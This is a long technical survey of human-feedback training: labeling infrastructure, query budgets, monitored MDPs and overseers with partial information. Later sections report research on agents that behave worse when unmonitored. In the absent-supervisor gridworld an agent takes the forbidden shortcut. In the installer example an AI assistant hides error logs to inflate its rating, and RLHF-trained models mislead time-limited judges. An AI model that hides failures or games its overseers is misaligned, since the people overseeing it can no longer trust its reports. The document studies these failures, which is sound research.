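Workers can answer "Failed to load", but the code checks only whether the majority chose the left clip. If most workers report that the videos failed to load, the code records a preference for the right clip. The interface of imitation makes this flaw more likely because it requires one number for every pair.

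### What a labeling service needs

| Part | Purpose | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question identifier | Links an answer to the behavior, the policy version and the person | Answers that arrive out of order attach to the wrong clips |
| Queue | Holds questions until someone is free and answers until the trainer reads them | Training stops or answers disappear |
| Deadline | Says when to stop waiting | One forgotten question holds up the run |
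| Reassignment | Offers an unanswered question to another person | Questions disappear with a person who leaves |
| Age rule | Decides what to do with answers about an old policy | Training gives too much weight to behavior that no longer occurs |

These parts affect one another. Suppose the service asks Anna to compare two completions, gets no answer for half an hour and reassigns the question to Ben, who prefers the first. Anna then answers that she prefers the second. If the service keeps only Ben's answer, the data won't show that they disagreed. If it keeps both at full weight, this pair counts twice as much as the others only because Anna answered late.

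Deadlines can also bias the data. *ResponseRank* treats response time as a rough clue to the strength of a preference, since people tend to take longer over close calls. If so, a short deadline would remove more close calls than easy ones, and the remaining answers would make the overseer look more decisive than the overseer really is.

How old an answer can be and still be useful depends on what it is for. A person's preference for clip A over clip B stays true after the policy has changed, so a reward model can still learn from it, although the comparison may be less relevant to what the policy does now. Direct policy updates with PPO or GRPO are more sensitive to age because they need recent completions.

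### What "asynchronous" means in current libraries

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compares 16 open libraries for asynchronous reinforcement learning. As usual for such libraries, "asynchronous" means that generation and training run at the same time, here on separate processors, so that the training processors don't sit idle during generation. Hugging Face did the survey while planning an asynchronous trainer for TRL, whose GRPO trainer alternated between generation and training.

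The survey compares the libraries on seven axes:

- how they coordinate their processes
- how they store completions before training
- how new weights reach the generating model
- how they handle staleness
- what they do with unfinished completions when the weights change
- whether they support LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters
- how they divide training among processors

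None of the axes covers who or what gives the score, or how long scoring takes. That suits the survey's purpose, because generation takes most of the time when a machine does the judging. But a researcher looking for software that supports slow overseers could read all seven comparisons and still not know which library to choose.

### How many readers would keep up

Hugging Face describes a typical GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight completions for each, or 512 completions. If one person spent a minute on each completion, judging a single step would take about 8.5 hours. The next table shows how long generation takes on one H100, an NVIDIA processor, and how many people would have to read at the same time to keep up.

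| Length of each completion | 7-billion-parameter model | Readers needed | 32-billion-parameter model | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 171 | 14 minutes | 37 |
| 8,000 tokens | 11 minutes | 47 | 56 minutes | 10 |
| 32,000 tokens | 45 minutes | 12 | 3.7 hours | 3 |

In one minute, a reader could only skim a long completion or check its final answer. At 0.75 words per token, a 32,000-token completion is about 24,000 words, which take 100 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading completions of that length in full would require a team of about 230 instead of three.

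Faster hardware makes the problem worse. With eight processors, the larger model would generate its longest completions in about 28 minutes, and the work would require 19 one-minute readers instead of three.

A large enough crowd can supply this many judgments. Rapidata, a company that sells human judgments through a programming interface, advertises more than 8,000 annotations a minute. At that rate, 512 judgments would use about four seconds of capacity. But a judgment that requires a minute of reading still takes at least a minute to arrive, and producing 8,000 of them per minute would need 8,000 people reading at once.

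A run of 1,000 steps would need 512,000 judgments. At a minute each, they would take more than 8,500 hours, or about four years for one full-time reader. An Atari run from 2017 used 5,500 comparisons, which would cover fewer than 11 of these steps.

### Could version tags work for people?

When generation overlaps with training, completions become stale even if the overseer answers immediately, because the policy changes while they are in storage. The libraries in the survey use three main remedies, each of which would affect slow human answers differently.

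| Remedy | How it works | Examples | Effect on answers that take hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version rejection | Tags each sample with its policy version and drops it beyond an age limit | NeMo-RL, PipelineRL, TorchForge | Wastes the person's work |
| Depth bound | Limits how far generation can run ahead of training | SkyRL, Atropos, Tunix | Stops generation until people catch up |
| Importance weighting | Adjusts a sample's influence by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the old one | verl, ROLL, OAT | Keeps the answer but may give it little influence |

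PRIME-RL, a library from the company Prime Intellect, combines all three.

With importance weighting, an action that the current policy would take half as often as the old one gets about half the weight. This is reasonable for a policy update. But if a person has spent ten minutes explaining that a completion was dangerous, the service shouldn't discard the warning because the policy currently rarely produces such completions. Training a reward model on the warning could preserve it.

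Age limits would also need different values. Open-instruct, from the research institute Ai2, lets generation run one step ahead by default and eight in production. Suppose a person answers after two hours and each step takes as long as generation does on one H100. With 2,000-token completions, the 7-billion-parameter model would be about 40 versions ahead by then, and the 32-billion-parameter model between eight and nine. With 32,000-token completions, the larger model would still be on the same step. A limit of eight versions would reject the same two-hour answer for the smaller model, probably reject it for the larger model with short completions, and accept it for the larger model with long ones.

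GRPO adds another difficulty because it compares all the completions in a group, so one slow reader can delay the whole group. If each of eight judgments has an independent 90% chance of arriving before the deadline, all eight will be ready only 43% of the time.

The tags would still be useful. A labeling service could use them to remove questions about policies that are too old before anyone sees them. This would waste a little compute on unused completions but save a person's time. Answers that arrive late could be used to train a reward model, which would score new completions immediately. The libraries already record much of the necessary information, so a researcher would mainly have to add the human queue and a second training process.

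### Software built around human labelers

Researchers have also designed software around the person giving feedback and connected it to the training code afterward. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface for five kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions of important features. Each piece of feedback can include a timestamp, a user ID, a comment and a measure of uncertainty. The system builds on the reward networks in the imitation library.

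Metz and colleagues wanted researchers to measure human error instead of assuming it. The software can show a person the same behavior again to test consistency, or return to examples with a known reward at several points in a session. Both checks can detect fatigue, which standard simulated teachers leave out. Metz and colleagues also suggested splitting β, the rationality constant in the Bradley–Terry formula, into parts for the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training and other influences.

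RLHF-Blender can train a policy while a person gives feedback, but the paper favors an offline mode because live training "might require careful synchronization or tuning". In offline mode, people judge recorded episodes, and the software can show increasingly skilled behavior to simulate training progress. This is a clever way to study how judgments change as a policy improves. But the person's answers don't affect what comes next, so offline mode can't show how a late answer changes a run. The system had not yet been tried in a large user study when the paper was published.

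Delay may also affect the people giving feedback. Metz and colleagues mention a study with 20 participants in which people could become frustrated if a robot ignored their feedback. A service that uses an answer hours later might easily give people the impression that their answer was ignored.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) takes data collection further with a platform that sends questions from a server to many labelers and stores their answers in a shared database. In its online mode, the platform regularly takes new behavior from the training run, so the policy and the feedback model can train asynchronously. One of its methods for choosing questions favors behavior close to the current policy's, so the questions are less out of date when they are chosen.

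They hired about 100 crowdworkers without experience in robotics or reinforcement learning and compared their labels on a driving task with expert labels. Workers saw either a task description alone or the description with five worked examples. In a third condition, the researchers also discarded labels from work that failed an accuracy check. Each addition increased agreement with the experts, which eventually reached 98%. Part of that gain is automatic, since a check against expert answers removes people who disagree with experts.

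Yuan and colleagues then trained policies with three sources of reward. The results below are averages for the training algorithm IQL. Driving scores are success rates, and the other scores run from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). The two robot rows use standard networks as reward models.

| Tasks | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, walking and running robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
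| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels did about as well as scripted ones on the moving robots, somewhat worse on the robot hand and better on driving. With another algorithm, TD3BC, the score for moving robots fell from 74.8 with scripted labels to 51.9 with crowd labels, but it rose from 63.3 to 71.8 when the reward model was a transformer. As in the experiments by An and colleagues, how useful human labels were depended heavily on the rest of the system.

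The crowd labels also did better on average than the scripted ones in all five Atari games tested, with 2,000 comparisons per game. The difference was tiny in three games, but in Breakout the score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, and in Qbert it was about 11,300 and 8,200. The human-trained policy had failed at Qbert in 2017, but it learned by playing, while the newer policies learned from recorded games.

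All these policies were trained on recorded behavior. The platform can run as an asynchronous service, but its main benchmark used it to label data in batches. The results are good evidence that ordinary people can provide useful labels, though they don't measure the effect of delay.

Experiments with people also need records that experiments with a reward function don't. SHARPIE is a framework for reinforcement learning experiments with people, and *Data Model*, part of its documentation, includes each participant's consent form and the times they agreed and withdrew. If someone withdraws halfway through a run, researchers can fairly easily delete that person's answers from a database, but removing their influence from a reward model may require retraining it.

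### Users as overseers

A company with a popular product already has many people reading its model's output. They judge it for their own purposes, and the company doesn't have to pay them for each judgment. But it is hard to work out what their behavior means.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for judgments in 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT. It used GPT-4 to find messages that expressed satisfaction, such as thanks, or dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582, so at least 87% contained neither.

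GPT-4 agreed with human annotators less on dissatisfaction, the more common signal, than on satisfaction. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for dissatisfaction and 0.69 for satisfaction. The human annotators agreed with each other at similar levels, so the difficulty seems to come more from ambiguous messages than from GPT-4.

To make preference pairs, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize what the user wanted. In one version of the dataset, the rejected completion is the one that annoyed the user, and GPT-4 writes a better one from the summary. In the other, the model being trained writes both completions. The user never sees the preferred completion in either version, so a complaint that an answer was too long is recorded as a preference for a shorter answer that the user might also have disliked.

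Models trained on the resulting 20,281 examples matched users' preferences better in the researchers' tests. In the main test, GPT-4 compared answers using a checklist of what each user had wanted. Without the checklist, GPT-4 didn't necessarily favor the answers written to suit the user. The checklist probably makes the test fairer to users, though it still relies on GPT-4's interpretation of what they said.

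The data come from live users, but the trainer receives them as a finished file. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains models on real conversations, using both users' written feedback and their earlier chats, and its experiments use fixed data too. It predicts major gains from an online loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, but leaves this to future work.

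Cursor, which makes a code editor, described such a loop in 2025 for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. Cursor released each new version to users, collected their reactions and trained on them, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

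These users answer within seconds, and the company keeps the policy fixed while it collects their answers. Cursor's system is therefore closer to a rapid series of batches than to the continuous service of 2017. When the model makes no suggestion, the programmer has nothing to accept or reject, so the data don't show whether they would have welcomed one.

Robots can learn from the public in a similar way. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) compares rewards for a robot that adjusts how it speaks to people in public while it is in use. The choice of reward matters because a long conversation, for example, can mean that a visitor is interested or that the robot hasn't answered their question.

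Users who give feedback are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users say thanks and 20% of the dissatisfied users complain, the company receives 16 thanks and 40 complaints. About 71% of the feedback is negative, although 80% of the users are satisfied. This skew alone needn't mislead training, because a better model would still receive fewer complaints.

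A change in who speaks up is more dangerous. If a new version satisfies 900 users and dissatisfied users are as likely to complain as before, complaints fall from 40 to 20. They also fall to 20 if the new version satisfies no more people than before but makes half of the users who would have complained give up and leave without complaining. A system that counts complaints would reward both changes equally. Praise is also hard to interpret, because ratings can reward flattery.

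When feedback is delayed, training favors whatever users notice first. A programmer may accept a suggestion immediately and discover a week later that it contains a serious bug. By then, a company that updates its model every two hours has released 84 newer versions and has already counted the acceptance as a success. To correct this, the company would need a record linking the bug to the suggestion and the version that wrote it, and a training method that can still use feedback that arrives this late.

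## Query budgets, refusals and absent overseers

People who judge behavior have limited time and are sometimes unavailable. Software for learning from preferences usually represents their limited time as a query budget that the user sets before training, and doesn't model their absence. In two lines of theory, the policy must instead account for the penalty for querying the overseer or for whether the overseer is available.

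### A budget fixed in advance

A user of imitation chooses the total number of comparisons. By default, the program spends 10% of them on the behavior of an untrained policy and divides the rest among the training rounds. The default schedule, called "hyperbolic", gives each round a weight of

1 / (1 + t)

where t rises from 0 in the first round to 1 in the last.

Suppose the total is 200 questions and there are five rounds. The program asks 20 questions at the start, which leaves 180. The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5, which add up to about 3.54, so the first round gets 180/3.54, or about 51 questions. The table compares this with the other two built-in schedules.

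| Schedule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hyperbolic | 20 | 51 | 41 | 34 | 29 | 25 |
| Inverse quadratic | 20 | 46 | 44 | 37 | 30 | 23 |

The hyperbolic formula resembles the 2017 one but is much flatter, because the last round gets about half as many questions as the first, however long the run is.

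The program computes the whole query schedule before sending any queries. Users can supply their own schedule function, but its only input is t, so it can't reduce the number of queries when the reward model already predicts the answers well or when the annotator has left.

A researcher can't schedule the questions to end early either. If a round has no questions, the program collects no behavior for it, and the default code for choosing clips then ends the run with an error message that no trajectories are long enough. The researcher could get around this by calling the training method several times with a new total each time. With the default settings, though, each call would again reserve 10% of its comparisons for the start and train the reward model on them 200 times as much as usual.

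The shape of the schedule may not matter much. Lee and colleagues used the error-free Oracle teacher to train PEBBLE with constant, decreasing and increasing schedules, and found that varying the rate brought no big gain in most tasks. They suggested that future work study schedules that adapt during training.

### What the count leaves out

Each comparison uses one unit of the budget, however much work it takes the annotator. If a user of imitation raises the clip length from 100 steps to 200, the annotator has to watch twice as much video for the same 200 comparisons.

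B-Pref also measures efficiency by counting queries. Lee and colleagues compare how well policies do under a maximum number of queries, which was 500 to 2,000 for the walking tasks and higher for the robot arms. In their pseudocode, a query that the teacher skips still counts toward the session's total, so if a teacher declines a fifth of 1,000 queries, the learner gets 800 labels. Counting skipped queries seems fair, since a person has to look at two clips before declining to compare them.

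Anyone can reproduce a count of the questions asked, and a simulated teacher has no working hours to measure instead. The count is also a reasonable stand-in for human effort when the questions are about equally hard, but they may not be once an algorithm starts choosing them.

### Informative questions can be hard ones

Lee and colleagues compared several ways to choose questions for PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, with ten runs of each. The simplest picked pairs of clips at random. Uncertainty-based methods started with a random set of candidates and kept the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. Coverage-based methods chose pairs that differed from one another, and hybrid methods combined the two criteria.

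The uncertainty-based methods did best. Coverage was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the Equal teacher, which labels close pairs as ties, the uncertainty-based methods received more ties than the others but still produced better policies. Lee and colleagues think this is because the reward model learns a lot from uncertain pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) applies the same idea to RLHF. According to the paper, active learning can significantly reduce the number of labels that supervised learning needs, because the learner requests labels only for the most informative items. This is again a claim about the number of labels, but a person may take longer to judge the chosen items.

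The ties in B-Pref suggest why. A reward model can be uncertain because its training data included nothing like the clips, which a person may find easy to compare. It can also be uncertain because the clips are almost equally good, in which case the person will struggle to compare them too.

How the software measures uncertainty affects which kind of uncertainty it finds. The imitation library has an option that trains several reward networks and requests preferences for the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. Users can measure disagreement in the predicted difference in return (the default), the predicted probabilities or the predicted winners. The table shows two pairs of clips and three networks.

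| Pair | Chance that the first clip wins, by network | Variance of the probabilities | Variance of the predicted winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51%, 49%, 51% | 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| Y | 60%, 80%, 95% | 0.02 | 0 |

All three networks score pair X as almost a tie, but one predicts a different winner from the other two. A program that compares predicted winners would therefore send X to a person, who might have to guess between two nearly identical clips. The other two measures would select Y.

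Asking fewer questions can take more time. If random selection needs 500 comparisons at four seconds each, the work takes 33 minutes. A cleverer method that needs only 300 comparisons is 40% more efficient by the usual measure, but if each comparison takes eight seconds, the work takes 40 minutes.

B-Pref can't show how often this happens, because its simulated teachers answer hard and easy questions equally fast. To find out, researchers would have to record people's time and errors under each selection method, as well as the final policy's quality.

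### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) defines active reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning with an explicit cost for each judgment. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to see the resulting reward, at a fixed cost c. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, including rewards it didn't see, minus the total cost of its queries.

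They first study the *multi-armed bandit*, a simple problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, as if playing several slot machines. They measure performance by expected regret over n rounds:

regret = E[Σ (μ* − R + cQ)]

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, R is the reward in a given round, and Q is 1 if the agent queried that reward and 0 if it didn't. The sum covers all n rounds.

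Suppose option A is known to give an average reward of 0.5, while option B gives an average of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. Each query reveals one reward and subtracts 2 from the agent's total, and 50 queries about B are enough to settle which average it has, for a total loss of 100. Afterward the agent earns 0.7 per round if B is better and 0.5 if it isn't, or 0.6 on average, which is 0.1 more than by always choosing A. This gain makes up for the loss only if at least 1,000 rounds remain. In a shorter run, the agent should always choose A and make no queries.

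One look at B would rarely settle the matter, so an agent that considered only the value of the next question would stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy in this kind of bandit is to keep asking for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that decides not to ask now will know exactly as much in the next round but have less time left to use an answer. A schedule in imitation can't express this strategy.

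*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the two extremes. If c is large compared with the total reward the agent can expect, the agent should never ask and should rely on what it already knows. If c is tiny, the agent can use an ordinary algorithm and ask every time.

Between these extremes, deducting reward for each observation makes learning harder. In the worst case, regret grows with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit but with n^(2/3) in an active one. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000. The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. Comparing them in an ordinary bandit sacrifices little reward, because the worse one yields almost as much as the better one, whereas in an active bandit every observation deducts c no matter how close they are.

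In longer tasks, what the agent asks about also matters. Krueger and colleagues tested a Y-shaped environment where a long corridor leads to a fork. Every policy has to go down the corridor, so knowing its rewards can't improve any decision, and ideally the agent would ask only about the two ends of the fork. Algorithms that estimated the value of each answer did better because they didn't ask about the corridor. A program that picked clips at random would use many of its queries there.

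The same algorithms did worse in a plain chain of states, where they queried too often. When the penalty for each query was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain, probably because it started with optimistic beliefs about the rewards. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

The model also assumes that the overseer answers every paid query immediately. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person on call has its own cost and suggest a price that varies with the situation. For example, a reviewer's time could cost more at night.

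### When the reward exists but nobody shows it

In a *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, the agent is not guaranteed an answer. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) add a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has states, such as "the owner is home", and actions, such as "ask for feedback", and it can penalize the agent.

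At each step, the environment produces a reward, and the agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward shown". The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including those it never sees. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is just as bad as if the owner were watching. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the monitor always shows the reward and imposes no penalty.

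Treating ⊥ as zero can be disastrous. In one example, an agent moves among three places, A, B and C. On a round trip between A and B, one move earns 2 and the other loses 10, for a total of −8. On a round trip between B and C, one move earns 1 and the other loses 1, for a total of 0. Before each move, the agent can choose without penalty whether to be monitored. If it reads ⊥ as 0, it can turn monitoring on for the move that earns 2 and off for the one that loses 10, so the trip between A and B appears to earn 2. The trip between B and C appears to earn only 1, so the agent will shuttle between A and B, losing 8 on each round trip.

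Parisi and colleagues compared five ways to handle ⊥ in a nine-cell grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and monitoring reduced the reward by 0.2 per step. The second version of the grid added cells with a penalty of 10, and the third also required the agent to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. Each method reached the same result in all 100 runs.

| Treatment of a missing reward | Plain grid | With penalties | With penalties and a button | What went wrong |
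|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Asked for monitoring only when rewards were positive, and walked over penalty cells |
| Skip the update | Failed | Failed | Failed | Always sought monitoring, and acted at random when the button was off |
| Learn the two kinds of reward separately, then add their values | Best policy | Best policy | Failed | Got stuck against a wall in one corner |
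| Learn them separately, but choose the environment action first | Best policy | Best policy | Failed | Never turned the monitor off |
| Fill the gap with a learned estimate | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy | Nothing |

The last method records the average reward seen for each action in each cell and uses it when the monitor shows nothing. Parisi and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, every reward is visible under some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. Missing rewards still slowed learning. When rewards were noisy, a version that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

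According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), a table of past rewards has limited use because it requires observing a reward for every combination of state and action. A language model hardly ever writes the same long completion twice, so it would need a reward model that can generalize instead of a table.

An agent also has to find out where rewards are visible. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untried is highly rewarding until an observed reward shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin far away, and a button that makes the rewards visible for a fee. An optimistic agent has no reason to press the button. It takes the nearby coin and sees no reward, so it keeps its high estimate of the coin's value and returns to it repeatedly.

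Their solution separates exploring from earning rewards. Some of the time, the agent goes to the combination of state and action it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects there. They tested this with several kinds of monitor, including one that hid nonzero rewards half the time and one with a panel of experts, only one of whom, chosen at random, was available at a time. Their method was the only one tested that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor.

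### Rewards that nobody will ever show

Some rewards may never become visible to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human supervisors who might never be available in the evening. The agent then can't learn the best policy, because nothing it sees could reveal whether an action in the evening is good or bad.

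Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about such rewards. Suppose that going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The agent should go up, even if the treasure is on the left. They call the best policy under this assumption *minimax-optimal*.

Assuming the worst too early would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which it tries to observe new rewards and episodes in which it acts on what it knows. It did better than the earlier exploration method from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 test problems and about as well in the other five.

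They also proved a limit on how many steps the algorithm can spend doing noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy. The limit is inversely proportional to the lowest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If an overseer responds to some action only 5% of the time, the limit is about 20 times as high as with an overseer who always responds. In a test with 5% visibility, an agent told in advance how the monitor works needed 30% fewer steps on average. It may therefore help to give a training program the overseer's working hours.

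Assuming the worst also has a drawback. A home robot that can never get feedback on watering the plants might let them die, because it would treat every way of watering them as potentially terrible.

### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a similar task in which an agent can reach its goal by a long path or a shortcut. A supervisor is present in some episodes and absent in others, and the agent can see which. The agent loses points only if it takes the shortcut while the supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long path every time, so a separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the penalty in every episode. The standard learning algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

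The agent was right given the rewards it received. The environment gave it a reward without the penalty, which is different from giving it no information. In a Mon-MDP, the agent would receive ⊥ for the shortcut when nobody was watching. An agent with a reward model could then apply the penalty it had seen in supervised episodes and take the long path whether or not it was being watched. This works only if the software records the supervisor's absence as a missing judgment rather than as approval.

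### Using these models with common libraries

The Mon-MDP papers come with code in their own repositories, mostly for small grids. None of the interfaces described earlier, from imitation's to NeMo Gym's, has a setting for the price of a judgment or a built-in way for the policy to decide whether to request one.

A penalty for requesting reviews would be fairly easy to add. In TRL, for instance, a language model could write a marker to request a review, and the reward function could subtract the penalty whenever the marker appeared. Missing judgments are harder to handle. If the function returns None for completions without a marker, TRL by default counts them as 0, as in the first method in the grid experiment. A model could then learn to request reviews only for answers likely to score above zero. The "normalize_then_sum" setting gives such completions no weight, which resembles the second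 method, so the model would learn nothing from unreviewed answers.

To use the method that worked in all three grids, the researcher would have the function return a reward model's estimate for any completion that no person had judged. Standard RLHF already uses such estimates, but it normally does so for every completion and doesn't let the policy influence when a person judges one.

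## Overseers who see only part of the behavior or can be influenced by it

Even when an overseer answers every question, the judgments that reach the trainer may be wrong. The overseer may see only part of the behavior, or the policy may change the overseer's mind or tamper with the judgment before the trainer reads it. Software that treats the overseer as an instant oracle, a batch labeler or an asynchronous service normally assumes that none of this happens.

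Let s be everything that happened in an episode and G(s) its true value. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring s to s′ depends only on G(s) − G(s′), so the first assumption is that the overseer knows about everything that affects either value. The second assumption is that the trainer receives the overseer's true judgment whatever the policy does. If D is that judgment and D̃ is the number that reaches the trainer, then D̃ = D.

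Adding random errors to a simulated teacher relaxes neither assumption, because the policy still gains nothing by hiding its behavior or flattering the teacher.

### An installer that hides its errors

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, removed the first assumption. Their overseer sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief about what might have happened. The overseer then compares average values under that belief. Standard RLHF takes the resulting choices at face value, so it learns the following function instead of G:

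G_obs(s) = the average of G over everything that the overseer thinks could lie behind O(s)

In the main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on graphics processors. The overseer reads only the log. The assistant can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to the command, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed. The assistant earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for CUDA. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt, or 5 + r if it hides the failure, where r measures how much the overseer dislikes concealment.

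Suppose r is 1 and half of all attempts succeed. If a log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An overseer who finds these equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, so the overseer prefers the log that doesn't mention CUDA, even though a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

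| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True average | Average as the overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. This policy looks better than the truly best one because it makes the overseer overestimate it, here by 1.5 points on average. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. RLHF would select honest logging only if the overseer were more than 5/(5 + r), or about 83%, sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

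An overly suspicious overseer causes a different problem. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and the overseer is 90% sure that a silent log means the assistant is hiding something. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but the overseer would value its log at −4.4. An openly logged attempt at the next installation averages −2.5, so RLHF selects that instead. The attempt will probably fail, but a visible failure at least shows that the assistant hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the policy corrects the overseer's underestimate but achieves less true value.

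Suppose that each course of events always produces the same observation, that the policy RLHF prefers is not truly the best, and that the best policy doesn't look best to the overseer. The preferred policy then provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This result already assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more labels would not help. It also covers DPO.

This model treats the overseer's belief as fixed, which makes it easier for the policy to hide errors. If an assistant always hides errors, its log is silent only when it has failed, and a person who noticed this would soon treat a silent log as a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the overseer knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, though they consider this unrealistic. It is especially unrealistic for a batch labeler, whose saved labels still reflect suspicions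 about an older policy.

The experiments needed no human participants and very little software. Each environment had a few states, and the reward model was a list with one number per state. The training data consisted of 28 pairs of episodes with a simulated overseer's exact choice probabilities. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four cases that Lang and colleagues list. When they built the overseer's belief into the learning algorithm, it found the best policy in three of the four.

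The remaining case has the same numbers as the table above, and the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command was set to discard error messages. The overseer's choices therefore show only the average value of these two kinds of success, so a reward function can give far too much credit to one of them and still fit the data perfectly.

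### What the overseer believes

The correction requires knowing what the overseer believes, which preference files don't record. When the overseer merely lacks information, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler method of training the reward model only on what the overseer saw. In the installer example, a reward model trained on the full record learns that hidden errors are fine, because the error appears alongside a favorable verdict. A reward model trained only on the logs could in theory score the error as bad when it later evaluates the full record.

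Overseers' beliefs about the AI system's abilities also affect their feedback. For example, a short route may be best for a perfect driver but a bad thing to reward in an agent that will stray from it. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. Two labelers who want the same things could therefore disagree about the same clips because they hold different beliefs about the agent.

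The software may also have too little information about the person. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an assistant that can read a user's messages and clicks but not the beliefs and goals behind them. A reward model without memory gives the same score to two situations that look alike, even if the earlier conversation shows that they differ. Estimating the user's hidden state from the history can distinguish them, but whether this improves the reward model depends on how accurate the estimates are and what preference data is available.

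### Judges with three minutes

People can also miss errors because they lack time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people with limited time to catch.

In their reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, so an evaluator reading 240 words a minute could read roughly a fifth of an average passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

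Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using the open library TRLX. They used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. In the programming task, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

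The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of wrong answers approved | Share of all judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
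| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers themselves barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

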